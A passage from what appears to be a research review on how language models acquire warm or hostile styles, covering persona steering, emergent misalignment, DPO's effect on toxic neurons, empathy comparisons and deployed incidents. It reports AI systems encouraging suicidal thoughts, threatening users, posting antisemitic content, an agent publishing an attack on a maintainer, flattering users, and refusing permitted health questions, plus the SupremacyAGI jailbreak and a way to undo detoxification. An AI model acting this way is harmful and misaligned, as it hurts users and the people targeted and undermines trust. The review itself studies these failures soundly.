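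To find out what the axis meant before post-training, Lu and colleagues extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. These completed phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. When steered more strongly towards the Assistant, the models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. They less often mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose.

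In the base model, the direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters was already associated with kind, professional humans. Lu and colleagues think post-training later added other associations, such as being an AI. The association in the base model is the most direct evidence that the Assistant inherits some of its warmth from people. But the test asked for self-descriptions, and a character who claims to be kind may still answer an anxious stranger badly. Some of what base models associate with helpfulness could also come from chatbot text in their training data.

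Models also drift easily from this default. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with code, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's last message predicted a model's position well, and messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability were among those that moved it furthest. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

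A model is more likely to give harmful answers when its persona is farther from the Assistant, but the kind of persona also matters. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. The team also tried activation capping, which adjusts the model's activations only when they fall below a typical level along the axis. On prompts designed to give the model a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. It caused no overall loss on four ability tests, including one of emotional intelligence.

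### Toxic and sarcastic features in GPT-4o

Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis start from traits or roles that researchers have chosen. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a method that does not need a list of traits in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. This second network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million.

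The OpenAI team then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad answers in a narrow domain, which had made it malicious in general. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each. Ten stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misbehave and subtracting them made the malicious versions behave better. To interpret these ten, the researchers looked at the passages of web text that activated them most.

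| Feature | Text that activates it |
|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Quotations from morally questionable characters |
| Sarcastic advice | Long satirical passages of bad advice |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines by fictional characters |
| Understatement | Fiction that plays down something important |
| Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and other experiences |

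The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect, and steering GPT-4o towards it made the model write like a comically evil character. But six of the ten features involved sarcasm, at least loosely. In a collection of chatbot conversations, the first three sarcasm features activated most on instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant. The toxic persona feature activated strongly on jailbreaks that tell a model to take on a character.

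Sarcastic bad advice is close to one of Hardaker's trolling strategies, which is to recommend something dangerous as if it were fun. GPT-4o seems to have separate features for sarcastic bad advice and open nastiness, although these features are more similar to one another than random ones are. Steering towards the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering towards the sarcasm and satire feature did produce factual errors. Sarcasm is not always trolling, since friends are sarcastic with each other too.

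The features can also reveal internal changes that behavioural tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on their test for malicious answers. Malicious answers appeared when a larger share of the data was bad.

Wang and colleagues think the model learned these characters in pretraining. The passages that activate the features fit that explanation, but they don't show when the features formed, because the team applied its dictionary to the finished GPT-4o. The Olmo checkpoints are better evidence about timing, though for different traits.

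### Recognising feelings and responding to them

*Whether, Not Which* found that base models recognise emotion as well as tuned ones do, and that neither kind needs emotional words to do it. A clinical psychologist wrote 96 short scenes that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, a table is set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn nearby. Classifiers trained on the models' activations separated these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. One such classifier marked none of 24 equally detailed neutral scenes as emotional, so it was not just detecting vivid writing.

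Naming the emotion was slightly harder, and tuning didn't help. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.988 and the tuned version 0.981. The base version grouped the texts mainly by whether they contained emotional words, while the tuned version grouped them mainly by emotion. Gemma 2 9B showed the reverse pattern, so this regrouping is not a general effect of post-training. One person wrote all the scenes, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters.

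Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, extended the comparison to a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Cadile defined empathy as willingness to abandon a task to help someone. The uncensored model separated empathetic from task-focused text about as well as two other assistants did. Steering it towards empathy usually worked, but steering it away produced empty replies or a single repeated word. The test used only 15 pairs of texts, so this is weak evidence. Cadile also suspects the direction measures a lack of focus on the task more than the presence of empathy.

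A model may recognise a feeling without expressing the same feeling in its reply. Bollepally and colleagues measured how closely the activations of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct matched a direction for the user's emotion. The average similarity fell from 0.239 on the user's message to 0.125 on the reply. The drop was largest for furious and angry users, and similarity rose slightly for grateful users.

They treat this match as one sign of affective empathy, but a good reply to a furious person should not be furious. The experiments with toxic opening comments found that people often match the tone of a thread. An assistant that recognises anger and doesn't repeat it may be avoiding this tendency. The study didn't include the base model, so it is unclear whether post-training is responsible.

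Ha and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activations that make its replies express empathy. For each of the three EPITOME mechanisms, they averaged the activations from 100 replies that used it and subtracted the average from 100 that did not. Adding this vector at a middle layer raised the intended score in all three assistants they tested, but also changed the other scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for explorations raised the exploration score by 0.57 on the 0-to-2 scale and lowered the emotional reactions score by 0.225. The extra questions may have replaced sympathetic phrases.

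The overlap between the vectors predicts some of these side effects. The vectors for emotional reactions and explorations were nearly at right angles to each other, but the vector for interpretations pointed partly away from both. Steering towards more interpretation tended to reduce emotional reactions in two of the models. A developer therefore can't increase empathy as if it were a single setting. The distinction also matters for hostility, because in Lahnala's experiment explorations reduced toxicity but emotional reactions did not.

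The scores are uncertain. The EPITOME classifier gave the three unsteered models between 0.02 and 0.32 for explorations, while GPT-5 mini, using the same written criteria, gave the same replies between 0.90 and 1.15. Both methods showed that steering towards emotional reactions and explorations worked, but their results for interpretations did not always match.

Telling a model to be a particular kind of person also changed its empathy scores, but mostly through changes in activations outside the space that the three vectors span. Only about 3% of the change (measured by squared length) lay within that space. The vectors are still relevant, because three random directions would capture less than 0.1%.

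### What DPO does to toxic components

The evidence so far shows that hostile styles remain available after post-training. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, tried to explain how that can happen. (This is a different Lee from the one who surveyed Americans about toxic Reddit accounts.) They studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 with 24 layers. Each layer contains 4,096 neurons, and together these add the following to the activations x:

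output = Σ over neurons i of σ(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ

Neuron i has an input pattern kᵢ and an output vector vᵢ. The function σ makes the neuron strongly active when the input x resembles kᵢ. The neuron then adds a multiple of vᵢ, which makes certain words more likely.

To find the toxic neurons, the team trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then searched for neurons whose output vectors pointed the same way as the classifier's toxic direction. One of these vectors promoted obscenities and words such as "garbage" and "trash". Another promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

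They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet training hardly changed the parameters. Every set, including the toxic output vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in x away from the input patterns of the toxic neurons, which made those neurons less active.

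Lee and colleagues undid this by picking seven toxic neurons, out of about 98,000 neurons in the model, and multiplying their input patterns by ten. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, with no loss of fluency.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) disputes that DPO works mainly by making toxic neurons less active. It set only the toxic neurons in several pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activity levels. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction came from elsewhere in the network.

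Both results can be true. Amplifying seven neurons proves that the model still contains parts that can produce abuse, but it doesn't prove that DPO worked mainly by making those parts less active. The objection challenges Lee's account of how DPO lowers toxicity, but not the finding that the toxic vectors survive.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also describes DPO as changing the probabilities of outputs without erasing what the model has learned about the rejected ones. Its method uses the same kind of pairs but trains the model until a classifier can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless continuations using the activations at each token. A separate penalty limits the damage to ordinary writing. Like filtering toxic text out of pretraining, this erasure might make a model worse at recognising abuse.

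### Whether post-training only selects

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training "only tunes its volume". In Olmo 3, a rudeness vector from an early checkpoint clearly affected the finished assistant more than a random direction did, which would not be expected if post-training built the assistant's styles anew. The team found mostly the same in the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. For that trait, the early direction either changed too much in late pretraining or stopped working during post-training.

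Transfer from base model to assistant is a fairly easy test to pass, though. Lee's team found that DPO barely changed any of GPT-2's parameters. If post-training changes a network so little, most directions that had an effect before will still have one afterwards, whether or not the training also added something new.

A stricter version of the claim is that post-training leaves the representations unchanged. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six methods of preference training on three kinds of model and found that whether this is true depends on the method. PPO, the algorithm traditionally used for RLHF, largely preserved the original geometry. DPO often weakened features or rotated them, which changes more than their strength. These changes made preferred and rejected text harder to distinguish using the activations. Two other methods made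 them easier to distinguish. The results also varied between models, and they concern preferences in general, not rudeness.

The claim would be seriously weakened if researchers found a trait that steers the finished assistant but has no counterpart in any base checkpoint. The Olmo study wasn't designed to find one, because it started from four traits that people already display online: three faults and humour. A better candidate would be the stock sympathy of chatbots, which few people write to each other on forums. If a vector for that style steered the assistant, and no vector extracted from the base model produced more than ordinary human kindness, post-training would have created at least that part of the assistant's manner.

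## Comparisons with human replies: how warm models sound

In most blinded comparisons, readers rate a chatbot's answers to worried people as more empathetic than human answers. But many of the human answers came from busy strangers, and the person who had asked for help almost never rated the answers.

### Chatbots and physicians

In the best-known comparison, from 2023, Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians volunteer answers, and put them to ChatGPT. Clinicians rated both sets of answers without knowing the source. They judged 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians', according to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

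Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, pooled 13 such studies, all using ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. None of the raters in these studies knew which answers came from a chatbot. On average they rated the chatbot 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). If ratings follow a normal curve, the chance that a random chatbot answer outscores a random human one is

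P = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.87 / 1.41) ≈ 73%

where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Individual studies varied enormously, however:

| Comparison | Chatbot's advantage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Hospital staff answering patient complaints | 2.08 |
| Physicians on r/AskDocs (Ayers) | 1.91 |
| Mental health professionals on social media | 0.97 |
| Clinic staff answering their own patients | 0.48 |
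| Neurologists, rated on a validated empathy scale | 0.15 |
| Dermatologists answering their own patients | −0.99 |

The Ayers result is near the top of the range. In the only two studies where clinicians answered their own patients and had access to their records, the chatbot did modestly better in one and clearly worse in the other. Physicians may well sound warmer to people they know than to strangers on Reddit, though two studies are too few to establish this.

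Measurement is another weakness. Of the 15 studies that Howcroft's team reviewed, 14 used improvised measures, typically a single question on a five-point scale. The other study used a validated scale and found the smallest advantage for a chatbot, but it covered only four patient questions.

The raters were all onlookers, and patients and doctors can rate the same answers differently. In one study of questions in English about lupus, patients with the disease rated ChatGPT's answers 1.32 points higher on a 10-point scale than answers written by rheumatologists. Rheumatologists who rated the answers saw a difference of only 0.13. Raters in every study also judged written text, which leaves out a physician's tone of voice and nods of encouragement.

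### Length, haste and the stated source

ChatGPT's answers in the Ayers study averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52, ScienceAlert reported. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) reused 65 of the questions, with both answers to each, to find out what readers were responding to. Each of 1,454 people read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants the true source and misled the rest.

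| Actual writer | Participants told "chatbot" | Participants told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The text affected ratings about three times as much as the label did. Even an answer credited to a chatbot scored higher than a physician's answer credited to a physician. Ruben's team give the chatbot's advantage as 0.56, but they divided by the spread of the differences between paired answers. Dividing by the spread of the ratings themselves gives about 0.8, which is close to the average in Howcroft's review and less than half the 2023 figure from clinicians' ratings.

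Eleven research assistants, who didn't know that any answers came from a chatbot, also scored the texts for 13 features on a three-point scale. The biggest difference was in how rushed the writer seemed (2.42 for physicians, 1.11 for the chatbot). The chatbot's answers also showed much closer attention to the patient's own case. The gaps in validating feelings (1.81 against 1.19) and reassurance (1.75 against 1.46) were smaller. Much of what readers call empathy here seems to be a sign that the writer took time, and a chatbot can give that impression with almost no effort.

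Part of the advantage comes from length. Howcroft's team reviewed a study of plastic surgery questions in which ChatGPT's full answers scored significantly higher for empathy than the clinicians' answers, but its brief ones did not. *Empathy AI in healthcare* also found that longer answers tended to get higher ratings for compassion.

Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, compared physicians' and chatbots' answers to 100 questions from a paid telehealth site. The physicians' answers averaged 194 words, GPT-4o's 477 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 889, even though physicians probably write more when patients pay them. Two coders classified the emotion in every sentence, and neutral information dominated all 100 of the physicians' answers and 99 of the 100 from each chatbot. A chatbot's answer can therefore contain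 more sympathy than a physician's simply because it is longer.

Knowing the source may matter more to people who are seeking support. Howcroft's team cite a study of online emotional-support chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their advantage once users learned that AI was involved. Ruben's participants, by contrast, only had to imagine being ill. When people can choose, they tend to want empathy from a person, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

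### Compared with ordinary commenters

Physicians wrote very little of the text that language models learn from. Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, made a closer comparison with the public. They took three posts from r/mentalhealth, a Reddit support forum, and collected 60 to 65 of the most upvoted comments on each. They then generated about as many replies with GPT-4 and scored everything with the EPITOME classifier, which marks each mechanism out of 2. These are the averages when GPT-4 had no instruction to be empathetic:

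| Post | Writer | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life feels pointless at 21 | People | 0.36 | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| | GPT-4 | 1.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Surviving a school shooting | People | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0 |
| | GPT-4 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Having paid for sex | People | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| | GPT-4 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 had the higher total on all three posts, entirely because it scored higher on emotional reactions. Only the human commenters showed they understood what the person was going through. One wrote that their spouse had also survived a school shooting and was now numb to it, a kind of comfort an assistant can't honestly offer.

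The classifier also gave full marks for emotional reactions to every GPT reply that contained "I'm sorry". With an instruction to be empathetic, GPT-4 gave the same refusal in 51 of its replies to the first post, saying it was really sorry but couldn't help, and suggesting that the user talk to a professional or someone they trusted. That refusal scored a total of 2, while the human comments averaged 1.67. GPT-4 was therefore warmer than the people on the forum by this measure, which gives more credit for an apology than for help.

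### Felt and expressed empathy

People may do badly in these comparisons partly because they feel more than they write. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment called Lend an Ear, which asked 968 Americans to support a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. (This Kumar is not the one who studied toxic Reddit accounts.) Another model scored the participants' messages, giving credit for encouraging the other person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding. It took points off for giving unrequested advice, dismissing feelings and turning the conversation to oneself.

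People's ratings of their own general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. After the conversations, 87% of participants thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the model rated only 9% as having done so effectively. About 22% of the messages, such as "You just need to move on", contained one of the faults. Many of these were probably sincere attempts to help.

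Participants improved quickly when an AI coach gave them feedback after each conversation. Their average score rose by about one standard deviation, and their conversations did not get significantly longer. Expressing empathy therefore seems to depend partly on knowing which conversational moves to make.

This could explain some of the models' advantage. A text predictor learns from what people wrote, so sympathy that a commenter felt but never expressed does not appear in the training data. Preference training then directly rewards the wording that raters like, but it can also make a model repetitive. When Kumar and Poungpeth's team had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, play the supporter, all four scored well but sounded alike.

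To measure how alike the messages were, the team compared each one with the most similar message from another conversation about the same trouble. On their scale, 0 means the two messages had essentially the same meaning. The models averaged 0.18 to 0.20, compared with 0.44 for randomly chosen human conversations and 0.35 to 0.38 for the most empathetic tenth. Some sameness seems to come with skill, but the models' messages were much more alike. Someone who talks to a chatbot every week might notice the repetition, which a rater can't see in a single reply.

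The scores came from a language model, which might favour the way language models write. The team checked the scores by asking 150 people to pick the more empathetic of two conversations. People agreed with the model 93% of the time when its scores differed by 10 points, and 51% of the time, about chance, when its scores differed by one point. But people had played the supporter in all of these conversations, so the check didn't test whether the scoring model overrates text by other models.

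### Imitating people on social media

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to imitate particular users of X, Bluesky and a political forum on Reddit. This differs from answering medical questions, where a chatbot writes as the Assistant. Each model saw a real post and a description of the user's interests and style, then wrote a one-sentence reply. A classifier trained to tell these imitations from real replies was right at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

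Toxicity was one of the most useful clues for telling the imitations from real replies on all three sites. The two also differed in how much positive emotion, affection and optimism they expressed. The analysis ranks the clues by usefulness but doesn't show whether the imitations scored higher or lower on each. According to a news report on the study, *Being too nice online is a dead giveaway for AI bots*, the imitations consistently scored as less toxic.

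The small Llama assistant that Bollepally and colleagues studied showed a similar pattern when replying as itself. Its replies matched the user's emotion more closely than any of nine others 85% of the time when the user was grateful, but only 10% of the time when the user was furious.

Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones in Pagan's study, which suggests that post-training adds a recognisable style. Llama 3.1 70B was no harder to detect than smaller models. But two of the less detectable base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, were also among the furthest from human replies in topics and emotions.

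The base models' text may be mild partly because Pagan's team generated it at a temperature of 0.8, a common setting that makes unlikely tokens rarer. It raises each token's probability to the power 1.25 (1/0.8) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a single token decided whether a reply was hostile, a 3% chance of hostility would fall to about 1.3%.

Examples worked better than descriptions. Including ten of the user's real replies in the prompt cut the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts cut it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning made some already tuned models harder to spot but several base models easier to spot. Even when the team picked the most human-looking of 20 drafts, the classifier was right 70% to 80% of the time, and toxicity became a more important clue on X and Reddit.

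One possible reason is that models given examples overdo the hostility. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models reply as particular Twitter users after reading some of their past tweets. When those tweets were toxic, the models wrote toxic replies too, and nearly all the models tended to exceed the user's typical level. Replies by the smaller of two Gemini models were mostly about as toxic as the most toxic tweets in the prompt. So a model that is too nice when given a description of someone can be too nasty when given that person's insults. This is further evidence that models can still write in a hostile style, and that a few examples are enough to bring it out.

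Human readers are easier to fool than classifiers. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed people a real Reddit conversation and a generated one and asked which was real. Pagan's team cite the results as evidence that models can pass this kind of test. They suggest that readers check whether a conversation is plausible and miss subtler differences in emotion.

### Warmth without judgement

A warm reply can be a mistake if it ignores what the user has said. Cuadra and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the user belonged to one of 65 groups, some defined by a hateful ideology. In one prompt, adapted from the Reddit post about life feeling pointless, the writer mentioned being a Nazi. GPT-3.5 acknowledged the distress and condemned Nazism. When the prompt also told it to be an empathetic chatbot, it offered comfort and didn't mention Nazism. This instruction often had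 the same effect on both models.

Comforting this user is not obviously wrong, since a crisis counsellor would also try to help a despairing person with vile beliefs, and might leave the argument for later. Replies that praise the belief itself are clearer failures. When users with low self-esteem asked for a compliment, GPT-3.5 applied the same formula to a Muslim user and an anti-Muslim one. It admired the first user's confidence in their identity and told the second that it took courage to confront "identifying as anti-muslim". The chatbot Blender made much the same mistake when it sided with people who were insulting someone.

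The models also failed to respond warmly to some people who needed it. When users asked for advice about their health care, GPT-4 gave a neurotypical user 222 words of sympathy and practical steps, but gave a stock refusal to users who said they were neurodivergent, depressed or fat. Google's Bard refused to engage with "I was raped" in all five attempts. The models may have learned from safety training to treat certain words as signs of a dangerous topic.

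Cuadra's team used models from 2023 and usually generated one reply for each combination of model, prompt and identity, so their examples show what could go wrong but not how often. The newer models in *FIGS* also changed their manner when a prompt told them to put accuracy first, but that study didn't test how they respond to hateful users.

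## Deployed systems: when hostility or excessive warmth appeared

People usually share only a chatbot's strangest replies, so the public record of deployed systems consists mostly of extremes. A single case can prove that a system is sometimes hostile or flattering in real use, but not how often. The cause is seldom clear either, because a reply depends on pretraining, post-training, the developer's instructions and whatever users or the live internet supply, and developers tend to explain only one of these.

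### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to sound like a young, good-natured American woman. Within hours it was repeating users' racist and political remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Microsoft took the chatbot offline, and by Friday its head of research had apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

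By Hardaker's definition, the users were the trolls, and Tay was in the position of the newcomer who answers in earnest. Tay could repeat users' slurs without having learned any in advance, so the tweets it parroted are evidence only of what users sent it. The tweets it composed itself would be more informative, but Microsoft's explanation doesn't separate what Tay picked up that day from what it had learned before launch. Tay also predates large language models, so it is a weak guide to their behavior.

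### Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a group of testers a far more capable chatbot, built into its Bing search engine with technology from OpenAI. In a long exchange with an Associated Press reporter, it complained about news coverage of its mistakes, called him short and ugly, and compared him to Hitler. O'Brien's *Is Bing too belligerent?* reports that the chatbot also claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. With Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, the same chatbot was excessively warm. It called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and insisted that he did not really love his spouse, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023).

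Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, attributed the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes reflected the tone in which people wrote to it. One would expect a text predictor to reflect tone, because an insult is evidence that more insults will follow. But O'Brien got defensive answers after just a few questions about the chatbot's past errors, so length can't be the whole cause.

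Microsoft's remedy was to cap Bing Chat at five turns per session and 50 per day, and to clear the context at the end of each session. It later raised the caps in steps, and they had reached 15 and 150 when Windows Central published *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. The caps gave quarrels less room to develop but did not change the model's ability to quarrel.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, instead told O'Brien that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic output and that it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to remove those guardrails. He also suspected that the training data included text from some dark corners of the internet. That may be true, but ChatGPT was also built on OpenAI's technology and insulted people much less often. If the two models had learned from similar web text, the difference must have arisen after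 pretraining. Microsoft did not publish enough about its post-training to settle this.

Microsoft was also vague about how common the hostility was. A vice president told NPR that the bad conversations were "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers, but that counts only the conversations that came to light. Microsoft reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so if each tester had held just one conversation, there would have been about 10,000 long ones. Nobody has reported what share of those turned hostile.

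A year later, users found a much quicker way to make the chatbot, by then called Copilot, hostile. This time they invented the character themselves, and the model only had to continue it. They told Copilot that they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and the legal requirement to worship it. Understanding AI reports that Copilot typically accepted the name, claimed to be the user's master and threatened to torture and kill people who objected. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and blocked it within days.

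### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave an unusually specific explanation when its chatbot turned hostile. Grok has an account on X that replies when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 the account began posting antisemitic remarks and graphic descriptions of rape. CBS News describes a reply in which Grok accused a woman called "Cindy Steinberg" of celebrating the deaths of children in a Texas flood, then hinted that her surname explained it. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. The woman was apparently fictional, and several users noticed that the story seemed to come from far-right troll accounts. Grok admitted the mistake more than once, and sometimes made further antisemitic comments later in the same conversation.

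The company's explanation changed over four days. On Tuesday it promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it and to improve the model's training. On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on Friday the company apologised and blamed "deprecated code", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports.

According to xAI's final explanation, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours until the company switched off Grok's account. The company removed lines one at a time or in groups to see which mattered, and blamed three, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced from its statement. The first told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second told it to reflect the tone and context of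 the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI said that together these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. The company deleted the instructions, tested the system again on simulated versions of the threads and added monitoring.

xAI removed instructions and observed the effect, which is a proper experiment, and none of the other developers described one. But xAI has an interest in the result, and it published its conclusion without data. Understanding AI provides some outside support, noting that the Grok chatbot on xAI's own website did not change in the same way. However, that chatbot lacked both the added instructions and the constant stream of posts from X, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two had more effect.

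xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. This is true only in a narrow sense. An instruction to match a user's tone doesn't contain any antisemitic memes, so Grok must have learned them in training or read them in the thread. A model with firmer post-training might have declined to match that tone at all. PolitiFact attributes Grok's repeated trouble to its training material as well as its instructions, and The Decoder points out that xAI has disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods. The best reading of the evidence is that the prompt and the live posts brought the style out. Where Grok originally learned it remains unknown.

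The hostile posts then became input for later replies. When a user asked Grok to choose between two names and it picked "MechaHitler", the reply attracted attention on X. Grok could read the reaction, and it began using the name in other conversations. Days later, xAI found that when someone asked its newer model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model searched the web and sometimes returned the MechaHitler meme. The company changed the prompts again, according to a statement that Willison quoted.

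### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent built on the OpenClaw software submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library, from an account called MJ Rathbun. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. The agent published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice, and replied with a link to it (Willison, 2026).

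The agent also posted a log of its actions, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). In it, the agent wrote that it had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and judged him a hypocrite. Under the heading "Counterattack", it then described writing and publishing a "scathing" post, whose main charge was that the project had accepted his 25% speed-up but rejected the agent's 36% one. The agent attributed the rejection to ego and insecurity, and listed "Fight back" among its lessons. The log contains no swearing or slurs, so a toxicity classifier might well pass it. The agent quoted Shambaugh's comment that the task was meant for human contributors but left out the reason. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project had set the task aside so that beginners could learn from it.

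If its operator told the truth, more is known about this agent's instructions than about those of most commercial chatbots. The operator came forward anonymously and shared SOUL.md, a plain-English file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. But it also included guidance to choose "charm over cruelty" and not be an asshole, and it contained no instruction to attack anyone. The operator's daily messages were usually a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After people complained about the attack, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, but left it running for six days.

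Shambaugh, who was well informed but was also the target, guessed that there was a 75% chance the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and produced posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have researched them. It later apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like someone trolling for fun. But the operator is anonymous, no full activity logs are public, and the file could be fabricated.

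The prompt is the most likely cause, though the model may have written part of it. OpenClaw agents can edit their personality files, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so outsiders can't trace the attack to any one model's training.

The persona selection model offers a plausible explanation. The file describes a proud programmer who never backs down, and the web has plenty of angry posts by programmers after a project rejected their contributions. A model playing such a character might write a similar post without being told to be cruel. Someone could test this by giving the same agent the same rejection many times, with and without the combative lines, but there is no sign that anyone has.

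The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. It is unclear how many similar attacks have followed. Matias (2026) predicted in November that both deliberate and unintended harassment by agents would become more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting examples.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

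The clearest case of a developer blaming post-training for a model's behavior involved excessive warmth in GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model markedly more flattering. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and endorsing bad decisions. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

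In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked useful on its own. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make the sycophancy worse in some cases.

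A small extra signal can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering reply scores 0.2 below an honest one on the main signal and 0.3 above it on users' ratings. Under the idealised formula for preference training, with β at 0.1, training on the main signal alone multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by exp(−2), or about 0.14. If the developer adds the two signals, the multiplier becomes exp(1), or about 2.7, which makes the odds of flattery about 20 times as high as with the main signal alone.

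OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. This is unsurprising if the trial measured the same approval that training had rewarded. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Afterwards it said it would treat personality problems as reasons to block a release.

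The evidence that post-training caused the behavior is stronger here than in the hostile incidents, because OpenAI identified a training signal and restored a model from before the change. Anthropic also notes that training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic. But OpenAI did not publish a test of the new signal alone, so how much it contributed is uncertain.

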